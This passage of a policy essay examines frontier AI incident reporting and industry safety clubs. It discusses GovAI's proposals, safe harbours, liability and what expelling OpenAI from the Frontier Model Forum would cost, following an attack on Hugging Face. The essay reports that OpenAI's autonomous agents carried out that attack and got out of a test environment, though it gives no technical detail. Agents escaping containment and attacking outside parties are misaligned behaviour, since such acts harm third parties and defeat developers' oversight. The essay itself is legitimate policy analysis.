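GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. The authorities did not uncover these incidents through mandatory reports. Californian officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with one another.

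GovAI would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would cover much of what a safety club wants to know. The Forum thinks voluntary exchanges are generally better for near misses, and warns that very broad reporting duties could discourage firms from sharing early signs of trouble. Both positions have merit, because firms may stop looking for near misses if they must report every one to a regulator, and may leave out the most embarrassing ones if they can choose what to report.

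GovAI also proposes more reliable ways to identify whose agent was responsible for an attack, and rules on what data developers must keep. A club would benefit from both even if it didn't help write them. Hugging Face couldn't name its attacker without OpenAI's help, and Anthropic couldn't have searched its transcripts if it had deleted them.

### Proposals for developers that do not comply

Other companies can sometimes put pressure on a developer just by asking questions in public. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that, within three days of OpenAI's announcement, executives elsewhere in the AI industry were demanding more details about the attack. OpenAI promised that day to publish a technical report once it had finished its review, but gave no date. It did publish the report, but Forlini found that it still had not disclosed everything at that point. This kind of pressure takes little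 effort from the other companies and leaves the developer in the club, but it only works once somebody has revealed that there was an incident.

The developers' own plans are weakest on penalties for non-compliance. The White House accord has none, though Zuckerberg described it as a start. The accord does call for an independent committee of each company's board to review reports on the company's safety controls (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A club could send its complaints to that committee, much as INPO's president wrote to the directors of Philadelphia Electric. That would at least make it harder for executives to keep a dispute to themselves.

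GovAI's seven recommendations rely more on investigation and repair than on punishment. Serious incidents and near misses would lead to an independent investigation. The developer would have to plan a fix, someone would check that the developer had carried it out, and other developers would receive the lessons. GovAI also wants governments to try safe harbours for firms that report early and candidly.

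OpenAI now faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, in which the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy doesn't excuse the company. People harmed by an AI company's carelessness should be able to sue it, and the threat of damages may make developers more careful. But a developer with a hidden incident will also notice that OpenAI's admission did not protect it from a lawsuit. The proposed safe harbour could make developers less afraid to report incidents by protecting the report, while leaving them liable for the harm.

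*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which circulated in November, is much stricter. Under its plan, the government would define levels of hazard, independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards, and companies that hid known risks would face real consequences. The examiners are modeled on federal oversight of major financial institutions and nuclear power plants. The framework's main criticism of the present system is that companies police themselves and outsiders typically arrive only after something has gone wrong.

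Other critics think that self-policing can't work without outside force. Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that the public needs strong legal liability, regulation, and a change in the race that pushes developers into unsafe decisions. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical of SAFA for a different reason. They told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new organisation.

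As critics say, nothing in the published plans would force a large developer to comply. The clubs may still be useful, since the Forum's members seem to share some findings voluntarily. The critics' arguments are strongest against relying on a club for the findings that a developer least wants to share.

### What expelling OpenAI would cost

If the Forum discovered that OpenAI had repeatedly withheld serious findings and the other five members expelled it, OpenAI would lose their confidential warnings, including those from Google and Anthropic, which build models much like its own. It would also lose its place on the board and perhaps some standing with regulators and customers, but it could keep selling its products as before.

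OpenAI could replace part of what it lost. It is already working with Google and Anthropic on SAFA, so its staff would still talk to theirs about safety. Many frontier developers also have their own channels to the US government, as Meserole told Congress. And if the Forum went ahead with its plan to share findings with outsiders, OpenAI might get some of them without rejoining.

The other members would lose private reports from OpenAI, one of the three developers with the strongest public models. They would still see whatever it published, and it published a good deal after the Hugging Face attack. But the private reports may be more valuable. Details of exactly how agents got out of a test could help a rival's security team, but they could also help anyone who wanted to repeat the attack. The Forum intends to use its exchange for material too sensitive to publish. A law that made every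 developer publish half of its findings would make members less dependent on the offender's private reports, but it would also halve what the offender lost. In the example with one large developer, the small members would lose 2.75 each by expelling it, and it would lose 1.

OpenAI's expulsion is more believable than that of the large developer in that example, because OpenAI is less dominant: Google and Anthropic would remain. When the example included a second large developer, whose findings half overlapped with the first's, an expulsion made the others lose 3 each and the offender lose 5. Whether the real losses are similar depends on how much the three companies' findings overlap, which nobody outside the Forum can measure.

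If the club tried to expel OpenAI, the company could claim that Google and Anthropic had voted to hurt a competitor, especially if the rules on sharing were vague. Microsoft, a board member and OpenAI's long-standing business partner, might also vote against expulsion or keep exchanging information with OpenAI afterwards.

The members would also have to consider how another accident would affect them. The attack on Hugging Face damaged OpenAI's reputation, but it also set off a wider push for AI safety that by September had brought the heads of several rival companies to the White House to answer questions. If OpenAI missed a warning because the Forum had expelled it, and its agents then did something worse, the companies that had voted for expulsion could expect to face the consequences too.
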